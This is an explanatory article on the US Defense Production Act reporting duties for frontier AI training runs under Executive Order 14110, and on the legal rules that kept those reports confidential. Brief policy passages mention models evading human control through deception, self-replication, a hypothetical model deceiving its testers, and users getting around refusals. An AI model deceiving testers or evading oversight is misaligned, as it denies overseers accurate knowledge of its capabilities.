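# Reporting frontier AI training runs under the Defense Production Act, and the confidentiality of the reports

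## Training runs and the Defense Production Act's power to demand information

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the United States government required companies developing the largest AI models to report on that work to the Department of Commerce. They had to disclose their training plans, who held the resulting models and how they protected them, and the results of their safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. President Joe Biden ordered the reporting in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (the 2023 order), using the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industrial mobilization. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency best known for export controls, collected the information through a mandatory survey that it sent out on 26 January 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order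 a year later. The public never saw the answers, because section 705(d) of the DPA restricts their disclosure.

### What the companies had to report on

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which at first have no useful values. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed the model data, measure how far its output is from the target and adjust the weights. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a developer that loses control of the weights in effect loses control of the model. BIS later proposed a formal definition of a training run in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal of official notices. The definition covers any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including the long first stage and later fine-tuning, such as adjusting a model to people's ratings of its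 answers.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of operations, which are single arithmetic steps on integers or floating-point numbers. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add a third, D = A × B + C, which BIS counts as two operations. The 2023 order set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for one run. Whether a run of that size is practical depends on the speed of the computing cluster, a set of machines networked closely enough to train one model together. At a sustained 10^18 operations per second, 10^26 operations take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years. At 10^20 per second, they take about twelve days. Few organizations have clusters that fast, so a government that knows where those clusters are has a fair idea of who could carry out such a run.

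Red-team testing is a structured attempt to find a model's dangerous capabilities and flaws. Testers act as attackers would, for instance by trying to get the model's help with a biological weapon or with breaking into software.

A red team needs a model to test, and by then a thief can copy the weights. The developer knows the scale of a training run much earlier because it has to secure the hardware first. Early notice therefore lets officials ask about security while the run is still going on. The 2023 order asked how companies protected the training process itself against sophisticated threats.

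However, most of the reasons BIS gave in its 2024 notice were about supply. Makers of military equipment, satellites, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI models, so the government needed to know how many American companies were developing the most capable ones and whether it should stimulate more development. It also needed to know whether the models would work reliably where an accident could kill someone, and whether a hostile party could disable or manipulate them. The danger that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use the models to develop weapons came last. This order of priorities fits the statute BIS was working under, which is about what industry can provide for defense.

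### Statutes, orders and rules

A statute is a law passed by Congress, and only Congress can amend or repeal it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can use a power that a statute already grants, but it cannot create one, and the next president can revoke it with a signature.

An agency that wants to regulate private parties normally starts by publishing a proposed rule, a draft that is open to public comment but not binding. If the agency then issues a final rule, the text goes into the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) and has the force of law.

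The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed this procedure in 2015 for the regulation that governs its own surveys, 15 CFR Part 702. According to its *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015), BIS proposed the text in March, received two comments and published the final rule in July without substantive changes. One commenter thought the DPA was outdated and unnecessary, and BIS replied that this was a question for Congress.

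On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the AI reports quarterly under a new section 702.7. The rule never became final, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, lists Part 702 as ending at section 702.6. BIS could still send out its AI survey in January 2024 without a new rule, because the 2015 rule already made its surveys compulsory.

### A Korean War statute

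Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could meet the industrial and economic demands of the Korean War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The original act had seven titles and included powers to requisition property, fix wages and prices, settle labor disputes and control consumer credit. Those powers had expired by mid-1953. In 2009, Congress repealed the four titles that contained them, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Defense Production* (2022).

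Three of the act's titles remain in force. Title I lets the president allocate scarce materials and make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Title III provides loans, grants and purchase commitments to expand production. Title VII holds the general provisions, including the power to demand information. Administrations have used the act for purposes as different as building missiles and speeding up deliveries of baby formula.

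This range is possible because *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) defines "national defense" broadly. The term covers military and energy production, aid to foreign militaries, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also covers emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, which includes computer systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. None of this depends on a war, and the act's statement of policy calls on agencies to assess the country's industrial base continuously, in peacetime as well as in emergencies.

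The definition does not mention AI or computing. To bring commercial AI models under it, BIS pointed to their uses in defense products and to a finding by Congress that military production depends on the general competitiveness of American industry. In 2024, critics disputed whether that was enough.

Under a sunset clause, most of the act expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, and the act has occasionally lapsed between them. A few provisions are exempt from the clause, but Section 705 is not among them. However, it allows the president to use the information power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter".

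### Section 705(a) to (c)

Section 705(a) allows the president to demand information and reports from "any person", require people to keep records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The president may do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The act defines "person" to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, other organized groups, and state and local governments. A company does not have to be a defense contractor to be covered.

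A demand for information must be necessary or appropriate, in the president's discretion, to enforcing or administering the DPA. In 2003 Congress specified that this power includes gathering information for studies of industry's ability to support the national defense. The government can therefore question an industry in order to study it, with no plan to buy or order anything. Without the 2003 addition, the power might be read narrowly to cover only checking whether a factory had obeyed a priority order. The government relied on the addition for the AI survey.

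Section 705(a) also requires the president to issue regulations before anyone uses the power. These must ensure that a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and that no adequate and authoritative data are available from a federal or other responsible agency. BIS interprets the second condition in its own favor. Under its 2015 rule, a survey may ask for information identical to what another agency holds if BIS cannot access that agency's data.

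If someone refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience of that order as contempt. Under section 705(b), a company can keep its original records where they are if it supplies a certified copy or agrees with the government on what they contain.

Section 705(c) makes willful refusal a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations, but the possibility of prison or a contempt ruling is more serious. Section 707 protects companies from damages and penalties for obeying a DPA rule or order, even if a court later declares it invalid.

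### From the president to BIS

Section 705 gives its power only to the president, who delegates it. The current delegation is in *Executive Order 13603*, which Barack Obama signed in 2012. The law firm Covington, in *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), describes the order as a standing framework rather than an emergency measure, so an agency can use it without a declared crisis. Section 104(d) of the order assigns the Secretary of Commerce to analyze whether industries can support the national defense. Section 802 gives department heads the president's Title VII powers for the tasks the order assigns them, and lets them delegate those powers further. Commerce delegated its share to BIS.

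The order is less clear about subpoenas. It expressly grants the subpoena power for priority contracts, industrial loans and some other functions, but not for the industry analyses of section 104(d). However, the grant is part of a list that begins with "shall include", so it could be read more broadly, and the BIS regulation provides for subpoenas without qualification.

### An ordinary survey

BIS normally starts a survey at the request of another agency, often the Defense Department. The two agencies choose recipients based on how likely each is to have relevant information. Recipients can include universities, charities and suppliers of raw materials several transactions away from the finished product. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal paperwork, checks the questionnaire before it goes out. Typical questions concern employment, suppliers,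 customers, finances, research and business strategy.

Part 702, which BIS reproduces in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys*, leaves recipients little room:

- They must return a complete answer by the deadline. Totals do not count where BIS asked for particulars.
- BIS may exempt a recipient that has no physical presence in the United States, no connection with the subject or less than a year in business, or for which answering would be impractical.
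- Extensions generally last no more than two weeks, and asking for one does not stop the clock.
- A non-disclosure agreement with a customer or supplier is no excuse, since the duty under the DPA overrides private contracts.

Before the AI scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran a survey on a similar subject. Around 2010 the Defense Department grew concerned about the risk that a globalized market in network equipment posed to its information and weapons systems, and asked BIS to study American telecommunications networks. BIS's *Supporting Statement* to OMB describes a planned one-time questionnaire for about 900 companies. It estimates 14 hours of work for each, or 12,600 hours in all, at a labor cost of $441,000. BIS said it had carried out some 42 such assessments in the previous twenty years. The survey ran under a standing OMB approval, number 0694-0119, which BIS cited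 again in 2024 for the quarterly AI reports.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, *National Security Assessment*, 89 network operators, including telephone and cable companies, internet providers and data center operators, provided information about their security practices, their use of outside contractors and the equipment they had bought. Some of the questions went well beyond industrial statistics. Companies had to account in detail for foreign-made hardware and software, and to say whether they had found any "unauthorized electronic hardware" on their networks. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the questionnaire, and its story, which ran in the Washington Examiner as *Obama invokes Cold-War law to unmask Chinese telecom spyware*, presented the survey as a hunt for Chinese cyber-spying.

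BIS had used the DPA to ask private companies about their security more than a decade before it questioned AI developers. The precedent is limited, because the telecommunications survey was a single request about operating networks, while the 2023 order called for continuing reports that included models not yet built.

The carriers' trade associations objected in a letter of 8 June 2011 to the Commerce Secretary, Gary Locke, which Fierce Network quoted in *Commerce Department probed carriers over Chinese equipment security concerns*. They complained that nobody had told them how the government would use and share the data. They also criticized the use of the DPA, with its criminal penalties, in a field where carriers had traditionally given information voluntarily. BIS had told OMB that it would publish a report based on aggregated data and send the public version to any respondent who asked,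 but it restricted the report to authorized staff at the Defense Department and other designated agencies.

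## The rules that kept submissions from the public

Section 705(d) of the DPA already restricted disclosure when the telephone carriers complained in 2011, and BIS added its own regulation in 2015. Two broader laws also applied before the first AI report arrived. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to leak business secrets. Together, these rules made it very unlikely that an outsider would obtain a company's report, though it was less certain that section 705(d) alone could defeat a FOIA request. The rules mainly kept reports from the public, not from the rest of the government.

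### Section 705(d), clause by clause

Section 705(d) applies to "information obtained under this section", meaning anything the government collects with its section 705 power, whether by survey, subpoena or inspection. It does not apply to information the government demands under another law, so it would not have covered the proposed reports on foreign cloud customers.

The protection applies if the president deems the information confidential or if the person supplying it asks for confidential treatment. Congress set no test for such a request, so a company does not have to show that the information is a trade secret or that its release would cause harm.

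After either event, nobody may publish or disclose the information. The clause does not specify to whom, which matters when another agency or a congressional committee asks for a copy. A developer that reported a training run to BIS could still announce it the next day, because the restriction applies to what the government obtained.

The one exception is that the president may release the information after determining that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Consumer protection or public curiosity would not be enough, but the DPA defines national defense broadly enough to give a president some room to publish a warning about a dangerous model. The clause gives outsiders no way to force the decision.

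Anyone who willfully violates the ban can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both, the same maximum penalties as for refusing to answer a survey. The penalties apply to "any person", which includes contractors as well as officials. Read literally, the clause could also cover a newspaper that published a leaked report, although such a prosecution would face serious First Amendment objections. An official who accidentally emailed a report to the wrong address would not have acted willfully. Section 705(d) does not give a company whose report is disclosed the right to sue for damages.

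### The regulation, 15 CFR 702.3

In the Federal Register (2015), BIS announced that it deems all survey responses confidential, so the first trigger applies automatically. Companies can still request confidential treatment. BIS acknowledged that such a request would probably be redundant, but it kept the option because the statute provides for both triggers.

Under the regulation, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, holds the president's delegated power to lift the protection. The official in charge of the surveys therefore also decides whether national defense requires releasing an answer.

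In Part 702, BIS defined "confidential" to mean only that section 705(d) restricts disclosure. It did so to prevent confusion with the lowest of the three levels of classified information, which is also called "Confidential". The eCFR still carried the definition in 2026. In its September 2024 proposal for quarterly AI reports, published in the Federal Register, BIS also promised section 705(d) protection for information it called "extremely sensitive".

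### Does section 705(d) defeat a FOIA request?

Under FOIA, which Congress passed in 1966, a federal agency must release a record on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. An agency's promise of secrecy does not by itself exempt a record. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws*, people have used FOIA to obtain information that companies thought the government would keep confidential.

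Exemption 3 is for records that another statute specifically protects. There are hundreds of these statutes, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 3*. A secrecy clause can qualify in two ways:

- (A) it requires the agency to withhold the information and leaves no discretion on the issue; or
- (B) it sets particular criteria for withholding, or refers to particular types of matters to be withheld.

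According to U.S. Department of Justice guidance, statutes enacted since the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite the exemption expressly. Section 705(d) is older, so that requirement does not apply to it.

Congress adopted the two-part test in 1976 to overrule the Supreme Court's decision in *FAA v. Robertson* (1975). The Court had accepted an aviation statute that let officials withhold information if its release would harm the person objecting and the public interest did not require it. Congress thought the statute gave officials far too much freedom.

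The closest ruling on language like section 705(d)'s came two years later. At the time, American exporters had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign country asked them to join a boycott of a friendly nation. The American Jewish Congress requested the exporters' reports. Commerce released statistics but withheld the reports under section 7(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1969. This clause had the same two triggers as section 705(d), and an exception if the head of the department found withholding "contrary to the national interest".

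In *American Jewish Congress et al., Appellants, v. Juanita M. Kreps*, Judge Spottswood Robinson (1978) held for the federal appeals court in Washington that section 7(c) did not qualify. It failed part (A) because the department's head could choose to release the information. It failed part (B) because it protected everything that Commerce might collect under the act, including any records "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing it, so Congress could not have considered whether each kind of information needed secrecy. Its "national interest" standard was also no more specific than the "public interest" standard that Congress had just rejected.

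Most of this reasoning fits section 705(d). The president has discretion to release information, and the clause covers anything the government collects under section 705(a), which also extends to whatever is "necessary or appropriate" to administering the act. The clause can cover aircraft parts, telephone networks and AI training plans, so it does not obviously refer to a particular type of matter.

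The government's best argument is that "the interest of the national defense" is more specific than "the national interest". Robinson noted that Congress had approved of a clause in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that allowed publication only where it posed no undue risk to "the common defense and security". But that clause identifies the harm publication might do. In section 705(d), national defense is only a reason to release information, and the section gives no reason for withholding it. The DPA also defines "national defense" broadly, which further weakens the argument.

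*Seymour v. Barabba* (1977) helps the government a little. The same appeals court accepted a statute that protected all information people furnished under the census laws, so broad coverage does not always disqualify a statute. However, the census statute left officials no discretion.

Congress has avoided this problem in other clauses. In 1979 it responded to Robinson's ruling by rewriting the export clause to expressly exempt older export data from FOIA. The DPA's own clause on foreign investment filings, 50 U.S.C. 4565(c)(1), also refers to FOIA, and a federal district court in South Carolina accepted it under Exemption 3 in 2021. Section 705(d) does not refer to FOIA.

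The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nonetheless treated the matter as settled, telling companies on its page for a space industry survey that their responses were exempt from FOIA requests. Commerce has also cited section 705(d) under Exemption 3. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3* lists four such citations in fiscal year 2025, and the Justice Department's table for 2024 lists one. The tables do not identify the records, so these citations may not have involved AI.

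Both tables put an asterisk next to statutes that a court has accepted, and section 705(d) does not have one. It is also missing from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) and the U.S. Department of Commerce's undated *Exemption 3 Statutes*, although both lists include the foreign investment clause. The Justice Department leaves out both statutes that courts have rejected and statutes that no court has considered, so section 705(d) could be either. In either case, BIS promised companies an exemption that no court was on record as accepting.

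Even if this argument had failed, officials would not have been free to publish the reports. Robinson pointed out that section 7(c) still barred them from releasing information voluntarily when FOIA did not require it. By the same reasoning, section 705(d) would still have stopped BIS from posting the AI reports on its website on its own initiative.

### Exemption 4, the Trade Secrets Act and classified records

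Exemption 4 offered stronger protection. It covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from a person. For decades, when a company had been compelled to provide information, courts generally asked whether releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store received from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

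A plan for a training run would usually meet this standard, because developers tend to keep the size and timing of unreleased models private and 15 CFR 702.3 is a written assurance of confidentiality. Since 2016, FOIA has also required that an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits disclosure. Since *Argus Leader*, courts have disagreed about what harm counts under Exemption 4.

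It is harder to say whether red-team results are commercial at all. A developer might lose customers over evidence that its model can help someone make a biological weapon. But in 2023, in a case about the suppliers of execution drugs, the appeals court in Washington ruled that commercial consequences alone do not make information commercial. A developer would have to argue that the results describe how its product performs, which is a good argument, though a judge might not accept it.

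FOIA exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold records but don't forbid it to release them. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, does forbid the release of most information covered by Exemption 4. Under the act, federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets, business processes or similar information without legal authorization. The penalties include dismissal and up to a year in prison. Unlike section 705(d), the act applies even if the company has not requested confidentiality and BIS has not deemed the information confidential.

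Exemption 1 covers records that the government has properly classified under an executive order. Deeming a survey response confidential under Part 702 does not classify it. An official with classification authority would have to determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause identifiable damage to national security. Executive Order 13526 lets the government classify a record even after a FOIA request for it arrives, if a senior official takes part and the agency considers each document separately. A government study comparing the defenses of all the largest clusters would probably meet the standard, though one company's training schedule might not.

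### A journalist requests a training plan

In March 2024, a journalist could easily have asked BIS for the part of a developer's survey response that described its next training run. *Bloomberg FOIA Commerce BIS and the SHOT Show* (2023), a request on a different subject that Bloomberg reporter David Kocieniewski emailed to BIS, gives contact details, cites FOIA and describes the records sought. It was later attached to a court complaint.

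BIS would have 20 working days to decide, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances, although agencies often miss these deadlines. Its staff would search the files of the office that ran the survey. If they found the company's survey response, acknowledging it could confirm that the company was planning a run above the reporting threshold, so BIS might refuse to confirm or deny that the record existed. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA used to raise a Soviet submarine. To justify it, BIS would have to show that the existence or nonexistence of the record was itself exempt from disclosure.

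A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify businesses and let them object before disclosing information that may be commercially confidential, so BIS would notify the company if it was considering releasing the plan. If BIS decided to release the plan anyway, the company could sue to stop it, which is called a reverse-FOIA case. BIS could skip the notice if it had already decided to withhold the plan, and it would probably withhold it.

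BIS would then go through the document, because FOIA requires an agency to release any portion it can reasonably separate from exempt material. It would probably cite Exemptions 3 and 4 to withhold the start date, the amount of computing power, the location and the security measures. The questions themselves would be harder to withhold, since BIS wrote them and did not obtain them from the company. Details the company had already published would also be hard to describe as confidential.

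The journalist would have at least 90 days to appeal to the Commerce Department's lawyers. If they upheld the decision, or missed their deadline of 20 working days, the journalist could sue in federal district court. The judge would review the matter afresh, and the government would have to justify each deletion. BIS would normally do this with a sworn statement, though the judge could also read the report in private.

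A judge who followed Robinson could reject the Exemption 3 argument and still rule for BIS under Exemption 4. The Argus Leader similarly beat the Agriculture Department on Exemption 3 in 2014 but lost on Exemption 4 five years later. The journalist would most likely get the questionnaire and perhaps some correspondence, but no training plan.

### Who else in government could read the reports

Section 705(d) does not mention other agencies. *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, considered whether Commerce could routinely give confidential export data to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The opinion concerned a different statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, so it does not settle the meaning of section 705(d). But part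 of that act's confidentiality clause had the same blanket ban on publishing or disclosing information.

The office started with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which allows an agency to share information collected by asking ten or more people the same questions with other agencies, as long as sharing is consistent with other laws. A rule that bars only disclosure to the public does not prevent this sharing. The office therefore looked at the debates in Congress to see whether the ban was that kind of rule. It found that lawmakers had worried about exporters' competitors, not other agencies, and concluded that the ban applied only to public disclosure. Officials who received the data would be subject to the same secrecy rules and penalties as Commerce employees.

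For information outside the Paperwork Reduction Act, the office proposed that the Secretary of Commerce make a general finding that withholding the data from certain agencies was contrary to the national interest. The Secretary would not have to consider every record. The president could direct the Secretary to make this finding, as President Jimmy Carter had done.

Either route might work for AI reports. The first is less secure because it requires at least ten respondents, and BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. The export debates are also no evidence of what Congress intended in the DPA. The second would require the Under Secretary to find that withholding the reports from an intelligence agency was contrary to the interest of the national defense, which would not be difficult.

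BIS could also point out that it normally conducts surveys for other agencies, as it did with the telecommunications survey. A survey would be of little use if the agency that requested it could not see the results.

Congress had a weaker claim to the AI reports than it had to export data. The 1979 act expressly required Commerce to give information to any committee with jurisdiction that asked for it. The committee had to keep confidential submissions secret unless its full membership decided that withholding them was contrary to the national interest. Section 705(d) has no equivalent, so BIS would have had an argument for refusing. However, FOIA's exemptions do not authorize withholding information from Congress, and the Justice Department has accepted a committee's request on a matter within its jurisdiction as the legal authorization that the Trade Secrets Act requires for disclosure.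 A committee that persisted would probably have obtained the reports. BIS could not have been sure that they would stay secret, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate.

Classification would have imposed tighter controls inside the government. Officials need a security clearance and a work-related reason to read classified documents, and must store them in approved places. Section 705(d) requires none of this, so the security of the reports depended largely on how BIS handled its email and files.

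Section 705(d) also does not limit how the government uses the information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also administers export controls, and the clause would not have stopped it from using an AI report to decide which technologies to restrict. BIS sometimes makes narrower promises itself. For another industry survey, it told recipients that their individual answers would not affect their eligibility for government funding.

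BIS usually publishes survey findings only as totals, as it did for the space industry. Totals protect individual answers well when hundreds of companies respond, but poorly when only a handful do. If only two developers reported their computing power and BIS published the sum, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With three developers, each could learn the combined figure for the other two. BIS could safely have published the number of companies that reported, but much more detail would have risked exposing individual answers.

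### The arguments over secrecy

In the 1979 export debate, Representative Lagomarsino argued that a government that forces businesses to hand over confidential information should protect it. Representative Alexander added that foreign competitors would benefit most from disclosure, because they did not have to reveal the same information.

Both arguments apply to frontier AI. A rival that knew the size and start date of a training run could estimate when the model would be ready and how capable it would be. A foreign intelligence service with the full set of reports would have the locations of the largest American clusters and an account of how each developer protected its model weights. The strongest reason for secrecy is that publication could have helped someone steal the models the government was trying to protect.

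Secrecy may also make companies more candid. The survey was compulsory, but BIS could not easily tell whether a developer had described every worrying test result. Developers also had some control over how much they tested. A company that expected its red-team results to become public might run fewer tests or write vaguer reports.

The confidentiality rules prevented anyone outside the government from checking the developers' claims. If a company publicly called its model safe but reported alarming test results to BIS, customers and independent researchers would not know. The public also could not tell whether BIS read the reports carefully and acted on them or filed them away. Access by other agencies and congressional committees was only a partial substitute for public access, because they did not have to tell the public what they found.

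Secrecy is much easier to justify for cluster locations and security measures than for the fact that a company had reported or had tested its model for a particular danger. The Commerce Department had drawn a similar distinction with boycott reports. While the American Jewish Congress was suing for the old reports, President Gerald Ford ordered the department to open new ones to public inspection, starting with those filed after 7 October 1976. Commerce could still withhold proprietary details whose release would put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Under 15 CFR 702.3, by contrast, BIS deemed every answer confidential in advance.

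## October 2023: what the executive order required to be reported

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require companies to report. The order did not itself oblige any company to do so. The Secretary was to act under the DPA, to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Critics later disputed whether the DPA could support such duties. Section 4.2(b) set the size at which a model or computing cluster became reportable. The remaining subsections, (c) to (e), concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies and relied on a different law.

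### What developers had to report

The first group of duties applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". A company could have to report before it had trained anything, and before anyone knew whether the model would be dangerous. The order did not define what counted as demonstrating an intent, though reserving tens of thousands of chips for a single training run probably would have.

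These companies had to describe their current and planned work on training, developing or producing such models. They also had to describe their physical and digital protections against "sophisticated threats" to the integrity of the training process. Integrity here means freedom from tampering. For example, an intruder who alters the training data can plant a hidden flaw in a model without stealing anything.

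Companies also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them and how they were protected. Ownership and possession can differ, since a developer's weights may be stored on a cloud company's machines. Both are harder to report for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Commenting on BIS's later proposal for quarterly reports, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, argued that open-source projects often have no clear owner and that central reporting could discourage their contributors. But few informal projects could pay for a training run large enough to require a report. Meta could, and it knows who owns its Llama models, although it cannot know everyone who has a copy.

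Companies also had to report how their models performed in red-team tests, and what they had done to meet safety objectives. The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST had 270 days to write it, until late July 2024, so the first reports would arrive months before the guidance. For that period, the order asked for the results of any tests a company had run on four dangers:

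- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons;
- finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and
- self-replication or propagation, in which a model copies or spreads itself.

The third danger is very vague. It could cover a model that operates machinery or one that manipulates an online discussion.

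According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a defense of using computing power as a regulatory trigger, the order did not require companies to test their models or adopt security measures, but it put strong pressure on them to do both. A company with no test results or security measures to report would look irresponsible to the regulator. The confidentiality rules limited that pressure, since customers and journalists would never see the reports.

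Developers had to provide all this "on an ongoing basis", but the order set no interval.

### What cluster owners had to report

The second group of duties applied to individuals and "other organizations or entities" as well as companies. Any of them that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. They did not have to report who was using it, for what purpose, or how they protected it.

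A cloud company that never trained its own model could still have to report its hardware. This gave officials a way to check the developers' reports. If a very large cluster had appeared and no developer had reported plans large enough to use it, BIS would have had a reason to ask what it was for.

### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

Section 3(k) of the order defines a dual-use foundation model as an AI model with five features:

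- It learns from broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the training data, such as the next word of a text, without people labeling each example.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, which is another name for model weights.
- It is useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety nationwide, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

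The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many kinds of targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. Because these are examples, other comparably serious risks would also count.

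Safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent qualifies even if its developer has trained it to refuse and filters its answers. Users sometimes find ways around such refusals, and someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model.

The definition and the interim list of tests overlap only partly. The definition includes chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and deception, none of which are on the list. A company that caught its model deceiving testers in early 2024 therefore had no express duty to report that result, unless the test also concerned one of the four listed dangers. Self-replication is on the list but is not one of the definition's examples.

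The reporting duties began at the planning stage, before anyone could measure a model's performance. The order therefore covered "potential" dual-use foundation models and identified them by the amount of computing power.

### The interim thresholds

Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reportable models and clusters, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to:

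- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations; and
- any computing cluster in a single datacenter, with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations rather than 10^26, for models trained on biological sequence data, which record the order of the building blocks in molecules such as DNA and proteins. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no publicly known model of any kind exceeded the general threshold in February 2024, but one appeared to exceed the biological threshold.

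The cluster's machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that fast links joined every pair of machines, either directly or through other machines.

The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward a model's total. Under California's 2025 law, which uses the same figure of 10^26, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

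### Working out whether a run or cluster was reportable

A developer can estimate the size of a run before it starts. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those are counted.

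Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is a little over a third of the general threshold, so the developer would not have to report the model. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is very close to this example. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates the computing power used to train AI models, puts it at 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

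With 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the result is different:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The developer would have to report this run. Training a model of that size crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so a developer could stay below it by using somewhat less data.

The biological threshold was flawed because it could cover models that did not fit the definition of a dual-use foundation model. By the same formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens of genetic sequences would use about 1.3 × 10^23 operations and exceed the threshold. But it would not have "at least tens of billions of parameters", and its data might not be broad. Section 4.2(b) applied the duties to "any model" above the threshold, while section 4.2(a) limited them to potential dual-use foundation models. A developer could have argued that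 the narrower wording prevailed.

The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, it would complete 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of full speed, the run would take about 29 days.

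Many developers do part of the training at lower precision to save time. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, at which rate about 50,000 chips reach the threshold. If a chip could perform 10^16 operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, 10,000 would be enough. The order did not say which precision to use, so an owner of 60,000 H100s would have been below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and above it in 8-bit. The words "theoretical maximum" favored the 8-bit figure, as long as that format was usable "for training AI".

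Smaller clusters could also train very large models, given enough time. At 40% of full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 25,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in 116 days, and they would be below the threshold at either precision. A company could also have split its chips between two datacenters, each too small to report. It would still have had to report the model, but officials would have lost their independent check on it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of computing providers in AI regulation, acknowledges that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training frontier AI, but says the reports would still be useful for identifying the relevant companies.

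### Which known models crossed 10^26

No publicly known model had crossed the general threshold by the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the largest models would pass it in 2024 if computing power kept growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, released in February 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the first model in its records to do so.

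The reporting duty covered planned and current training, so companies could have had plenty to report before any model above the threshold was public. xAI must have done at least part of the work on Grok-3 while the order was in force.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some of the best-known models around the threshold.

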